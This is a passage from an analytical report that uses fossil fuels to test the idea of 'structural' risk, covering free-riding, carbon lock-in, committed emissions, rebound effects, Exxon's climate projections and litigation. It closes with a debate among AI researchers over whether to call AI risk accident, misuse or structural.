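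Still, people are less calculating than the players in the game. Carattini and colleagues (2017) survey the evidence and conclude that some people do their part even in global dilemmas if they believe others are doing theirs. It matters a lot whether neighbours can see the effort, which favours solar panels over insulation. I doubt that such norms could achieve most of the cuts needed, because so much of the CO2 comes from power stations and steelworks that neighbours don't control. But they might make voters more willing to accept a law that cuts those emissions.

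### Is free-riding really what blocks climate policy?

*Free-riding* means benefiting from other people's restraint without restraining yourself. In the game, this is the main obstacle, but Aklin and Mildenberger (2020), in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, think this is a mistake. They reviewed statistics, archives and interviews with members of national elites and found the evidence for free-riding weak in relation to the theory's influence. Aklin and Mildenberger argue that governments worried mainly about free-riders would match one another's policies and do little until a treaty restrained the others, but they found neither pattern. They think the important conflict is between winners and losers within each country.

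Suppose we change the game so that a cut still costs a country 9.5 but brings it 12, because it also cleans the air and replaces imported fuel. The country would gain 2.5 by acting alone, so free-riding no longer explains a refusal to act. But if the cost falls on coal companies and their workers while the benefit is spread thinly over everyone else, the companies have more reason to oppose the cut than anyone else has to defend it, and the country may well do nothing.

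If this is right, "collective action problem" is too generous. The term implies that every government was responding reasonably to a bad situation, when some may have given in to an industry at their own citizens' expense.

Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment: Global Climate Policy and Collective Action*, reply that the standard models predict neither matching policies nor inaction, so failing to find them doesn't test the models. The game with 100 countries doesn't predict matching either, because each country is 8.5 better off not cutting, whatever the others do. And once the first cuts are cheap, a purely selfish country makes them without a treaty. Aklin and Mildenberger (2023), in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics*, maintain that evidence for free-riding is still missing.

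Kennard and Schnakenberg seem right about the logic, but a theory that fits both action and inaction explains little. It helps to ask *how much* a selfish country would do. Sweden has roughly 0.6% of the world economy. If a tonne of CO2 does $185 of damage and Sweden bears a share proportional to its economy, Sweden loses about $1 per tonne. Free-riding cannot explain why Sweden introduced a carbon tax in 1991, before any climate treaty, and now charges more than $100 a tonne. But for many years Sweden taxed manufacturers at a much lower rate than households, as one would expect if it feared losing business to foreign competitors.

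Both explanations can be true, because free-riding reduces how much a government wants to do and domestic conflict determines whether it does even that much. Their relative importance probably differs between countries. The dispute does mean that the game can't serve as a complete history of climate policy. The game shows why inaction would be likely even if every government served its citizens faithfully, but it doesn't show that every government did so.

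### Who counts as one actor?

The definition of structural risk used here relies on a *one-actor test* of whether the harm would have been avoided if a single person, firm, state or system had behaved differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe expect the risk to stay about the same if one agent changes its behavior, whereas Shah and colleagues require only that the change would not have *prevented* the harm. For example, an actor responsible for a third of the harm could greatly reduce it by stopping, but still not prevent it.

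In their version of the test, Shah and colleagues also mention only one person or AI system, not firms or states. A diagram in their paper adds a third idea, that no single agent is "at fault". Fault is a separate matter, because a person can deserve blame for contributing to a harm that would have happened anyway.

For fossil fuels, the effect of one actor's restraint depends heavily on how much that actor emits. A typical American car emits about 4.6 tonnes of CO2 a year, which warms the world by roughly two trillionths of a degree. If the driver sold the car, the difference would be too small to measure, though that doesn't settle whether driving it is wrong. China produces 32% of the world's fossil CO2, according to the Global Carbon Project. That is about 12.2 billion tonnes a year, the same as 1,900 of the one-gigawatt coal plants described earlier. It adds about 0.0055°C of warming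 every year, or more than a tenth of a degree in 20 years.

Other national shares are smaller but still substantial. The United States emits roughly 13% of fossil CO2, India 8% and the European Union 6%. The ranking changes when past emissions are included. Since 1850, the United States has emitted about a quarter of all fossil CO2 and China about 15%. Because emissions are so concentrated, the real game has fewer major players than one with 100 equal players. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* suggests negotiating with only the twenty or so largest emitters for this reason.

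People could get whatever answer they wanted from this test by choosing what counts as one actor. No man-made harm passes if humanity is one actor, because humanity could always have behaved differently, while almost every large harm passes if only individuals count. A sensible rule is to treat a group as one actor if it can make a decision and carry it out as a unit. American drivers can't do this, but the Chinese state can to a considerable extent, though it has to deal with provinces and industries that want different things.

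A usable version of the test would suppose that the largest actor of this kind does the best a competent and well-meaning actor could, and that everyone else then responds according to their incentives. A risk passes the test if serious harm remains.

Fossil fuels fit the claim that one actor's restraint changes little. If China stopped emitting fossil CO2 tomorrow and nobody else changed course, the world would still emit about 31 billion tonnes a year. The remaining budget for 2°C would last about 33 years instead of 24, though leakage (emissions rising elsewhere in response) would shorten that a little. The stricter claim, that one actor's behaviour makes basically no difference, holds for drivers, coal plants and most countries, but not for China, because nine years is a lot of time.

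Large actors can also change the choices others face. The Global Carbon Project finds that half of the emissions the world avoids through renewable energy and electric vehicles are avoided in China. Manufacturing on that scale makes solar panels and batteries cheaper for everyone, and in the game, every country cuts emissions for its own benefit once the cost is low enough. So a large state may achieve more by making clean energy cheap than its own share of emissions suggests, though other countries still have to buy the panels and stop burning coal.

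A risk isn't structural just because it would remain if one actor held back. If ten arsonists plan to burn down the same house, it will burn even if one of them stays home, but this is still misuse. To call the fossil-fuel case structural, one must also show that people burned the fuel because of ordinary incentives, which counting their emissions can't establish.

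## Why does the harm continue after it is understood?

In 1979 a panel of American scientists led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that doubling the CO2 in the air would warm the planet by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. Later research has narrowed the range but barely changed the central estimate. Roughly two-thirds of all the CO2 that people have released from fossil fuels has entered the air since the panel reported.

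Free-riding can explain only part of why the harm continues. A country that suffered all the damage from its own emissions would still have trouble giving up fossil fuels once it had built its economy around them.

### How a technology becomes hard to leave

*Lock-in* occurs when past investment, institutions and habits make a harmful technology hard to abandon. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist Brian Arthur showed how it can begin by chance. His model relies on *increasing returns*, meaning that a technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it.

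Suppose buyers choose, one at a time, between petrol cars and steam cars. Half of them value a petrol car at 10 and a steam car at 8, and the other half value them the other way round. Each car sold makes later cars of the same type worth 0.1 more, because makers gain experience and more garages stock the parts. At first everyone follows their own taste. But once petrol is 21 cars ahead, its lead is worth 2.1, which is more than the 2 by which steam enthusiasts prefer steam, so they buy petrol too and the lead keeps growing. If the two kinds of buyer turn up at random, one type of car is certain to win, on average after about 440 sales, but nobody can know in advance which.

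The worse technology may win. If steam cars improved faster with each sale than petrol cars did, everyone might be better off with steam, but a few early petrol buyers in a row could still keep steam cars from catching on.

Unruh (2000), in *Understanding carbon lock-in*, applied this reasoning to fossil fuels, using four sources of increasing returns from Arthur's work. Large factories spread their fixed costs over more units, and manufacturers learn from experience. Buyers come to trust that a widespread technology will last, and networks such as roads become more useful as they grow.

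In 1885 people considered the petrol engine the least promising way to drive a carriage, since it was noisy, smelly and dangerous. But petrol was a very cheap by-product of making lamp kerosene, and a petrol car's victory in an 1895 race led the carmaker Olds to switch to it. Industries supplying oil, glass and rubber then grew up around the car, and universities founded departments of highway engineering. In the United States, cement makers, paving-brick makers and motorists' clubs lobbied together for roads, and the government built them. Each addition made the car more useful and made it harder for any rival to catch up.

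Unruh calls such a combination of technology and institutions a techno-institutional complex. He thinks it can persist for a long time but not forever. His account is a narrative without a formal model, so it can explain why change is slow but cannot predict how long it will take.

Carbon lock-in requires only that leaving petrol is expensive now, so it can exist even if petrol was the right choice in 1900. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that markets often get stuck with an inferior technology, because anyone who could move buyers to a better one would make a profit. They may be right about the early car, since electric cars of 1900 had heavy batteries and a short range. But the profit motive does less to move buyers off petrol now, because nobody can charge the world for a stable climate.

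### Why a sensible owner keeps an old plant

A power company deciding whether to build a plant has to count the full cost, including construction. Once it has built the plant, the construction money is gone whether the plant runs or not. The company then compares only what it earns by running the plant with what it would save by closing it. *Assessing carbon lock-in* makes the same point about carbon-intensive equipment in general, which may be costly to build but is fairly cheap to run.

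Rhoden's *Optimal Retirement of European Fossil Fuel Power Plants* (2026) modelled this decision for 850 plants in 32 countries. The table's figures are in euros per megawatt-hour (1,000 kilowatt-hours) of electricity and use her assumptions about fuel, upkeep and running hours. The last column adds a carbon price of €80 per tonne, roughly the recent price in the EU's carbon market.

| Existing plant | Fuel | Upkeep | Running cost | With carbon price |
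|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lignite (brown coal) | 2 | 12 | 14 | 98 |
| Hard coal | 12 | 22 | 34 | 103 |
| Natural gas | 55 | 11 | 66 | 95 |

The International Renewable Energy Agency, in *Renewable Power Generation Costs in 2024* (2025), puts the average full cost of electricity worldwide at $34 (about €31) per megawatt-hour from new onshore wind farms and $43 (about €40) from new solar farms. A lignite plant that pays nothing for its emissions is far cheaper than either, so an owner who accepts everything climate scientists say can still lose money by replacing it.

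With the carbon price, new wind and solar are much cheaper than all three old plants. This is recent. In 2010 new solar averaged $417, so an old coal plant would have been cheaper to run even at a carbon price of €300. In the United States, which has no national carbon price, the think tank Energy Innovation calculated in *Coal Cost Crossover 3.0* (2023) that 209 of 210 coal plants cost more to run than new wind or solar would cost to build and run. The calculation included generous tax credits, which Congress cut back in 2025. Such comparisons also count only the energy produced, although a coal plant can supply power on a still winter night and a solar farm needs storage or a backup to do so.

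Owners have a further reason to wait. A company that closes a plant can't reopen it if the carbon price falls, so it may sensibly accept some losses to keep the plant open. Rhoden found that, because of this uncertainty, the carbon price must be about a tenth higher before closing pays. She also found that under a carbon price, gas plants close before coal plants, although they emit much less, because gas costs more and leaves the owner a thinner margin.

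According to her model, closing already pays at recent EU prices for every type of plant, yet many of these plants are still open. One likely reason for the mismatch is that she assumes an electricity price of €80 at all hours, while a coal plant that produces only a fifth of its potential output probably runs when prices are higher. She also leaves out the payments some governments make to plants for standing ready. These payments are an example of the institutional lock-in Unruh describes. He notes that regulators have often made investment in power plants almost free of risk, which helps keep the electricity supply reliable but weakens an owner's reason to close a plant.

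### Emissions already committed

*Committed emissions* are the CO2 that existing equipment will release if its owners run it for a normal lifetime. To estimate them, researchers list the world's power plants, boilers and vehicles with their ages, then multiply each one's remaining years by its annual emissions. Envirotec's *Committed fossil fuel emissions could jeopardize international climate goals* (2019) describes a prominent estimate based on lifetimes of about 40 years for power plants and industrial boilers and 15 years for cars.

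The IPCC's 2022 report on cutting emissions put the total at 660 billion tonnes from 2018 onwards (range 460 to 890 billion). Including planned power plants raises it to 850 billion. The Global Carbon Project puts the remaining budget at 150 billion tonnes for 1.5°C and 1,035 billion for 2°C.

The 660 billion tonnes are counted from 2018, while the budgets are for 2026. The world has released about 330 billion tonnes of fossil CO2 in between. Even if the equipment counted in 2018 had produced all of that, and nobody had built any more since, about half of the 660 billion would remain, which is still more than twice the budget for 1.5°C. In fact, companies have opened many new coal plants since 2018. Existing equipment could still run to the end of its life within the 2°C budget, though, if the world built little more that burns fossil fuels.

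*Use of evidence and expertise in UK climate governance* gives a figure of 936 billion tonnes of CO2 for the fuel in mines and fields that companies have already committed to exploiting, with nearly half from coal. This can't be added to the previous total, because the coal in an open mine may be the same coal that an existing plant will burn. The study behind IISD's *Existing oil, gas, and coal extraction sites need to be closed down* concluded that nearly 40% of this fuel must stay in the ground to keep 1.5°C within reach, unless people capture or remove CO2 on a large scale. Yet approvals have continued, and Aris (2025), in *Rich nations new oil and gas approvals to breach 1.5°C Paris threshold*, reports an estimate that projects approved in 2022 and 2023 alone could emit more than 24 billion tonnes.

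"Committed" is a strong word for these emissions, since a plant doesn't have to run for 40 years. But if it closes after 20, someone has to bear the loss, and shareholders, workers and taxpayers all have reasons to resist bearing it.

### Why better engines save less than they promise

Making machines use less fuel may not avoid this conflict. In *The Coal Question* (1865), Jevons, the economist who feared Britain would run out of coal, argued that more efficient engines would use up the coal sooner, not make it last longer as some of his contemporaries thought.

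His best example was Scottish iron. Ironmasters cut the coal they needed per ton of iron by more than two-thirds, but the industry's total coal use rose tenfold between 1830 and 1863. Output must therefore have grown more than thirtyfold. People found new uses for the cheaper iron, and some of it went into machines and railways that also burned coal.

Efficiency may not have caused the whole increase, because Britain was industrialising fast and demand for iron would have grown anyway. Measuring the effect of efficiency means comparing actual fuel use with what people would have used without the improvement, and nobody can observe that directly.

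Economists call the lost part of the expected saving the *rebound effect*. Suppose a driver covers 10,000 kilometres a year in a car that uses 8 litres per 100 kilometres, or 800 litres a year. A new car that uses 6 litres per 100 kilometres should save 200 litres. But each kilometre costs a quarter less in fuel, so the driver covers 11,000 kilometres and uses 660 litres. The driver saves 140 litres instead of 200, so the rebound is 60 ÷ 200, or 30%. Jevons was describing a rebound of more than 100%, in which total fuel use rises. For that to happen here, the driver would have to cover more than 13,333 kilometres a year.

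For cars, *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, puts the rebound at up to a third. Drivers also spend what they save on other things, such as flights, and leakage through lower petrol prices adds to the rebound. *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects* (Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies that tried to include such wider effects, and most of those studies put the rebound at 50% or more. Slides published by the British Institute of Energy Economics (2021) give an average of 58% for the 21 studies that used models of the whole economy.

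On that average, improvements that should save 100 units of energy save 42. Brockway and colleagues thought the studies were too few and too varied to combine statistically, and the economic models depend heavily on assumptions about how easily firms can replace labour and machinery with energy. The evidence for a large rebound is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any exact figure. Most estimates of the rebound are below 100%, so the evidence doesn't support the popular claim that efficiency is useless.

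Jevons's case was probably unusual, because coal was a large part of the cost of iron and buyers wanted far more iron than they could afford. A household with an efficient refrigerator has little reason to cool more food. Rebound also benefits people, who get more travel, warmth or iron for the same fuel. But it means that competent engineering, the natural remedy for an accident, removes less of a structural harm than the engineers calculate.

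### Harm that arrives late

Even a single world government, with no free-riders, might put off cutting emissions. Closing a coal plant costs money and eliminates jobs this year. The benefit is spread over centuries, and most of the people who would receive it cannot vote because they are children or not yet born.

Warming follows emissions sooner than is often assumed. Ricke and Caldeira (2014) found that most of the warming from a single release of CO2 arrives within about ten years. But the warming persists, and some of its effects take much longer to build up. Ice sheets take centuries to melt, so the sea keeps rising long after temperatures stop rising. A politician who cuts emissions today could live to see a little less warming, but not most of the flooding those cuts prevent.

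*Social Control of Technological Risks* observes that an innovation's benefits tend to be immediate, concrete and easy for individuals to capture, while its harms tend to be delayed, diffuse and shared. It also describes a pressure that the ecologists Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters identified in fisheries. When scientists are unsure how many fish a fleet can safely take, political pressure favours optimistic estimates, because the fleet wants to fish now. Charney's range of 1.5°C to 4.5°C left room for the same optimism.

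### The dilemma of control

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a more general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can control it easily, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). The dilemma therefore arises only if control becomes harder before people learn enough to act.

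Testing this on fossil fuels requires finding a date when the harm was understood well enough and change was still cheap. The table lists the main advances in knowledge, each with the world's fossil CO2 emissions that year.

| Year | What scientists knew | Fossil CO2, billion tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| 1896 | Svante Arrhenius calculates that doubling CO2 would warm the world by 5–6°C | 1.5 |
| 1938 | Guy Callendar argues that the warming has begun | 4 |
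| 1965 | Scientific advisers warn the US president | 11 |
| 1979 | Charney's panel estimates about 3°C for a doubling | 20 |
| 1990 | The IPCC publishes its first assessment | 23 |

*Social Control of Technological Risks* treats climate change as a poor fit for the usual pattern of a newly discovered harm. When chemists found in the 1970s that chlorofluorocarbons (gases used in refrigerators and spray cans) could destroy the ozone layer, the issue reached governments quickly. By the time governments took up CO2, scientists had known the basic mechanism for more than a century and had confirmed two to three decades earlier that it could matter. On this view, the world failed to use what it knew, partly because companies with a stake in the issue spread doubt.

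But justifying control takes more than knowing the mechanism. Arrhenius expected a doubling of carbon dioxide to take thousands of years at the rate people were then burning coal, and as a Swede he welcomed the prospect of a warmer climate. Few of Callendar's colleagues believed him. Even the advisers of 1965, who took the danger seriously, suggested scattering reflective particles on the ocean rather than burning less fuel. A well-informed government did not clearly have enough evidence to act until the late 1970s.

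Coal use would have been easiest to control around 1800, before factories and cities depended on it, but nobody then had any idea of the harm. This is the first half of Collingridge's dilemma. By Arrhenius's time, the economy he lived in already ran on coal.

Moving away from fossil fuels would have been expensive in 1979, but some steps were affordable. France raised nuclear power from less than a tenth of its electricity in the early 1970s to about three-quarters by 1990, because it wanted to depend less on imported oil. Unruh cites a 1980 British government study that found cost-effective ways to cut the energy used per unit of national output by 20%, though some of the saving would have been lost as greater efficiency led people to use more energy. But solar panels were far too expensive for large-scale use, and drivers had no good substitute for petrol.

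The strongest case for acting in 1979 is that much of today's fossil fuel system had not yet been built. Annual emissions have nearly doubled since then, and China built most of its coal plants after 2000. Replacing the existing system would have been expensive, but governments could have steered much of the new construction away from fossil fuels and funded research into alternatives for a small fraction of what closing plants early costs now. For perhaps twenty years, people knew enough to act and could still have avoided the growth.

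Collingridge proposed remedies for the dilemma. Genus and Stirling list them, and they include keeping several technical options open and avoiding dependence on a few very large, specialised installations. *Collingridge’s dilemma and technoscience* (2010) points out that the dilemma also rests on an assumption about power. That assumption is doubtful for fossil fuels, because no single body could have controlled the world's fuel use at any time.

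The dilemma also suggests that control keeps getting harder as a technology spreads. This was true of fossil fuels for about two centuries, but falling wind and solar prices have since made it cheaper to avoid a tonne of CO2 than it was in 1979. Even so, much of the damage that early action could have prevented is now unavoidable, because about half of the CO2 released since 1979 is still in the air.

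## Were malice and incompetence really absent?

Clarke and Whittlestone gave fossil fuels as an example of a technology that causes harm while working properly, without anyone setting out to misuse it. Dozens of American cities, counties and states now argue in court that oil companies understood the danger decades ago and misled the public about it. If the plaintiffs are right, the standard example of harm without malice includes a lot of bad behaviour, and anyone who uses it has to explain how much that behaviour matters.

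### What scientists knew before 1979

In 1900 the Swedish physicist Knut Ångström reported an experiment that gave physicists a reason to ignore Arrhenius's 1896 calculation. Changing the amount of CO2 in a tube barely changed how much infrared radiation got through. Many concluded that the CO2 already in the air absorbed all the infrared it could, so adding more would make no difference. They were wrong, because extra CO2 still traps heat high in the atmosphere, where the air is thin and dry. Physicists did not show this convincingly until the 1950s.

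Callendar, a British steam engineer, revived the theory in 1938. He calculated from the readings of about 150 weather stations that the world had been warming by about 0.005°C a year, and he attributed more than half of this to CO2. He thought the warming would be good, because it would help farmers in the north and delay the next ice age.

Many scientists still expected the sea to absorb nearly all the extra gas. In 1958 the American chemist Charles David Keeling began measuring CO2 continuously on Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii, and within a few years he had shown that the concentration was rising every year. It averaged about 316 parts per million in 1959, compared with almost 428 now.

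Keeling was one of five scientists who wrote about CO2 for President Johnson's advisers in 1965. They expected about 25% more CO2 in the air by 2000 and warned that this could change the climate markedly, in ways that might harm people. Days after the report came out, the president of the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, described the warning at its annual meeting. So by the end of 1965 both the US government and the oil industry had heard the warning, although nobody could yet predict the size of the temperature rise with much confidence.

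### What Exxon's scientists projected

The best-documented case of a company's knowledge of global warming is Exxon, which merged with Mobil in 1999 to form ExxonMobil. In *Assessing ExxonMobil’s global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes examined 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers by the company's scientists. They found 16 projections of future temperature in seven internal memos and five published papers, dating from 1977 to 2003. The company's scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of the projections, usually with academic colleagues, and the other four came from outside research.

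Supran and colleagues compared each projection with the temperatures later recorded, up to 2019. They counted a projection as accurate if the difference between the projected and observed rates of warming was within the uncertainty in the two. Ten of the 16 projections (63%) were accurate. Some documents included several versions of one projection, with higher or lower emissions. Counting each graph or table only once, ten of 12 (83%) were accurate. On average, the projections showed 0.20 ± 0.04°C of warming per decade, almost the same as the 0.19 ± 0.03°C in 18 academic and government projections from the same era.

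A vague projection passes this test more easily, because wide error bars leave more room for a match. Only three graphs had no error bars, and the two that failed were among them. Supran and colleagues therefore also calculated a skill score, on which 100% is a perfect match and zero is no better than predicting no warming. The average score was 67%. The projection that an Exxon scientist showed to senior managers in 1977 scored only 22%, because it predicted too much warming. One from a confidential 1982 briefing scored 82%, so Exxon's managers had a good forecast by the early 1980s.

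Exxon's public statements differed from its internal research. A 1988 internal memo included a proposal to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science. In 1999 Lee Raymond, the chief executive, said that climate projections rested on unproven models or "sheer speculation". His successor, Rex Tillerson, said in 2015 that nobody really knew how the effects of 600 parts per million of CO2 would differ from those of 450, though a 1982 company graph implied a difference of 1.3°C. Exxon's scientists had also predicted that human-caused warming would become detectable around 2000, but in 2004 the company still said the science was too uncertain to measure the human role.

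ExxonMobil publicly accepted in 2006 that climate change posed risks. The Wall Street Journal's *Inside Exxon's Strategy to Downplay Climate Change* reports that Tillerson and other senior figures kept trying to cast doubt on how severe the effects would be. The article is based on internal documents and interviews with former executives.

### What the company replies

ExxonMobil (2015) accused activists of cherry-picking employees' statements to suggest that its researchers had reached firm conclusions decades ago. In *Testimony of Darren Woods October 2021*, its chief executive told Congress that the company had never spread disinformation about the climate. ExxonMobil's *Understanding the #ExxonKnew controversy* (2021) describes the accusations as a campaign that activist groups coordinated with public officials. When the 2023 study appeared, a company spokesman told Scientific American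 (*Exxon's Own Models Predicted Global Warming*) that its understanding had developed along with that of other scientists, and that its research had led to nearly 150 papers.

The complaint about cherry-picking is weak against the 2023 study, which used every temperature projection found in the available documents. A better defence is that the company published its findings in journals rather than keeping them secret. But that doesn't explain why its chief executive called such models speculation, and the closer the company's research was to mainstream science, the harder his remark is to explain.

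Two of the study's three authors, Supran and Oreskes, have given expert input to some of the lawsuits against oil companies. A law firm that represents several of the plaintiffs paid Oreskes for 3.5 hours of consulting in 2017, but the study states that the firm played no part in the research. The Wall Street Journal reports that the Rockefeller Family Fund, which has put millions of dollars into a campaign against oil companies, paid for part of the research. These interests are a good reason to check the work. The comparison with temperatures is easy to check because the graphs and the weather records are public. Choosing which public statements to compare with the graphs involves more judgement.

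ExxonMobil also objected that an earlier study had lumped together what Exxon and Mobil said before they merged. Supran and Oreskes (2020) responded by re-examining paid opinion pieces in the *New York Times* from 1989 to 2004, and concluded that Exxon, Mobil and the merged company had each misled the public in its own way.

Ed Garvey, who measured CO2 for Exxon in the late 1970s, told Scientific American that nobody tried to steer his team's research and that the company's leaders didn't listen. His account suggests that Exxon funded honest science and then ignored the results in its public relations. That is bad behaviour, but it is different from planning to harm anyone.

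### What courts have decided

The most important lawsuit so far is *Suncor v. Boulder*. In 2018 the city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and the oil company Suncor for part of the local cost of climate change, such as damage from larger wildfires. They allege that the companies marketed fossil fuels deceptively and so increased their use. Random Lengths News' *Oil Companies Ask Supreme Court For Get-Out-Of-Jail-Free Card* (2026) reports that Colorado's Supreme Court voted five to two in May 2025 to let the suit proceed.

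The companies took the case to the US Supreme Court, which heard it on 5 October 2026. CBS News' *Supreme Court wrestles with energy companies' bid to block major climate-change lawsuit* explains that the question is whether federal law prevents the suit. The companies, supported by the Trump administration, say Boulder is using state law to regulate pollution from all over the world. Boulder says it is suing over deceptive marketing and production, and that states have always been able to compensate people for injuries within their borders.

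Justice Samuel Alito has withdrawn, so the remaining eight justices could split evenly, which would leave Colorado's ruling in place. They could also decide that the appeal came too early, according to National Law Review's *Suncor v. Boulder County*. Law360's *Justices Unsure Climate Lawsuits Are A Constitutional Matter* describes justices who seemed reluctant to call such suits unconstitutional but doubted the suits could succeed. The decision was still "forthcoming" on 20 November, according to *How 3 Pending Cases May Reshape State GHG Liability Rules* (Andrée, Christensen and Paul, 2026), and CBS News expects it by summer 2027.

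The Court's ruling in the Boulder case will not settle whether the companies deceived anyone. No court in that case has examined the question yet, so the deception remains an allegation there. *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* (Kusnetz, 2026) reports that the ruling could decide whether more than two dozen similar claims proceed. Meanwhile, some of those claims continue in state courts, including one by two Native American tribes in Washington State (Adlin, 2026, *Oil Titans Lose Quick Appeal Bid In Wash. Tribal Climate Case*).

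ExxonMobil has won one related case at trial. New York's attorney general accused it of misleading investors about how it allowed for the cost of future climate rules. Ostrager (2019), in *People v Exxon Mobil Corp*, ruled that the state had failed to prove this. But he wrote that he was deciding "a securities fraud case, not a climate change case", and that he did not mean to absolve the company of responsibility for contributing to climate change. His ruling therefore provides little evidence about what Exxon told the public in the 1990s.

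Supran and colleagues report that the Philippines' Commission on Human Rights concluded in 2022 that the big fossil-fuel producers, including ExxonMobil, had wilfully obscured climate science. But the commission is not a court, and Supran was one of its witnesses.

### Between malice and innocence

A person can cause harm without wanting it and still deserve blame. The Model Penal Code, a template for state criminal laws that American lawyers published in 1962, distinguishes purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. The table adapts these categories to technology, using the example of a factory whose waste poisons a river, and adds the case in which nobody could have known about the harm.

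| Grade | What the actor thinks | The factory owner |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Wants the harm | Poisons the river to ruin a rival downstream |
| Known side effect | Doesn't want the harm but is practically sure it will follow | Knows the waste kills fish and dumps it because that is cheap |
| Recklessness | Knows of a serious risk and takes it without a good enough reason | Has read that the waste may be poisonous and doesn't check |
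| Negligence | Misses a risk that a careful person would have seen | Never asks what is in the waste |
| Unforeseeable accident | Could not have known, however careful | Dumps waste that every chemist of the time thinks harmless |

Almost everyone who burned coal in 1900 belongs in the bottom row, since many physicists dismissed Arrhenius's calculation that carbon dioxide would warm the planet, and even he saw no danger in that warming.

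People's positions began to differ after 1965. A driver in the 1970s would rarely have heard of the problem and still belonged in the bottom row, but the federal government had heard of it from its own advisers. Supran and colleagues cite evidence that the American Petroleum Institute had been aware of possible human-caused warming since at least the 1950s, the coal industry since the 1960s, and electric utilities, General Motors and Ford since the 1970s. A single engineer's memo can count as awareness, so these dates don't show that a whole company believed in the danger.

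It is hard to call the utilities and governments of the 1970s reckless, because people needed electricity and most alternatives were expensive. "Negligent" better describes a utility that received a warning and never looked into it. Exxon did look into it, and by 1982 it had a forecast of warming that was close to right. From then on, the company sold oil knowing that warming would probably follow.

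After the IPCC's first report in 1990, governments and large energy companies knew that warming was a side effect of burning fossil fuels. Drivers learned this gradually over the following years, but many had no other way to get to work. This doesn't settle how much blame falls on someone who knows about the harm but adds almost nothing to it.

Nobody belongs in the top row, since even the harshest critics of the oil companies don't claim that they wanted a warmer planet. The evidence of bad intent concerns what the companies said. A company that tells the public something it knows to be false intends to deceive, even if it doesn't want the planet to warm. This report doesn't count that deception as misuse of fossil fuels, because the customers used the petrol for driving. So "no malice" is true only in a narrow sense, but most people who hear the example probably take it to mean that nobody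 did anything seriously wrong.

Incompetence is no easier to rule out. The International Energy Agency estimates that governments spent more than $1 trillion in 2022 on keeping fossil fuels cheap for consumers. Free-riding can explain why a government won't tax carbon to benefit foreigners, but not why it subsidizes fuel for its own citizens, which leads them to burn more. Some governments were responding to an energy crisis, and some feared riots if prices rose. But many could have protected poor households at lower cost by giving them money.

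### Leaded petrol, a worse case

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped petrol engines from knocking, a fault in which the fuel burns at the wrong moment. People had known since antiquity that lead was poisonous, and by early 1923 Midgley had lead poisoning. In October 1924 five workers died after making the additive at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey.

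Doctors and public-health researchers, including Alice Hamilton of Harvard, warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison people in the streets. A government committee tested drivers and garage workers in Ohio for several months. In 1926 it reported that there were no good grounds for a ban, though it asked for more research. For the next four decades the lead industry paid for nearly all of that research.

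The makers of leaded gasoline knew that lead was a poison, but in 1926 it was still uncertain how much harm the small amounts in exhaust would do. Their conduct can therefore fairly be called reckless. They had a serious warning and a possible alternative in ethanol, which also stopped engine knocking, but General Motors held the patent on using lead.

Like the oil companies later, the makers of leaded petrol had no wish to hurt anyone. The two cases differ in how early people could foresee the harm and how many people had to change course to prevent it. In the 1920s General Motors, Standard Oil of New Jersey and the chemical company DuPont together controlled the additive, and a different decision by General Motors might have prevented most of the damage. Leaded petrol therefore probably fails the one-actor test, which the burning of fossil fuels largely passes.

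Removing the lead was also comparatively easy, because cars run well without it. As American refiners cut the lead in petrol in the late 1970s, the average amount in people's blood fell by more than a third in four years. Refiners can't take the carbon out of petrol and still have a fuel, and the CO2 from burning it stays in the air far longer than lead stays in the blood.

### Is "accident" an excuse?

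In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher David Krueger (2023) objects to dividing existential risks from AI (risks of human extinction or something comparably bad) into accidents and misuse. He argues that most of this risk is structural, "like climate change". He thinks that calling a disaster an accident excuses developers who should have seen it coming, and that calling it misuse suggests a villain, when almost nobody wants to destroy the world. In his view, the usual culprits are somewhat selfish people who accept some risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit.

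AI safety researcher John Wentworth replied that, to him, "accident" typically means an obvious risk that nobody dealt with, as in most industrial accidents. Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, pointed out that people blame each other for accidents all the time. President Carter's commission on the "accident" at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for example, assigned plenty of blame in its report. Byrnes wanted to keep some word for outcomes that an AI's designers never wanted, because newcomers tend to assume that any talk of AI catastrophe is about villains.

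Rohin Shah, later the first author of the Google DeepMind paper on safety, objected to Krueger that calling a product failure an "accident" prompts people to ask why the maker didn't fix the problem, whereas "structural" suggests that nobody in particular was at fault. People asked that question of Boeing, he noted, after the 737 MAX crashes. Krueger conceded that this was a good point. He still thought "structural" often describes reality better, because talk of accidents leads people to expect that more careful developers would solve the problem, and so to overlook the incentives to be careless.

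This is partly a dispute about English usage, as Byrnes noticed. Krueger later added that he objected mainly to treating accident and misuse as the only two options, and Byrnes agreed. But Krueger also wrote that "a known side-effect is not an accident", and the history of fossil fuels supports him. By 1990 at the latest, governments and energy companies knew that their actions would cause warming, so calling the warming since then an accident would be misleading.

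Shah's warning applies to fossil fuels too. Calling climate change a structural risk describes only what would have been needed to prevent the harm. Many people can still be guilty, though an oil company accused of deception would welcome the label as an excuse.

### How much warming would honesty have prevented?

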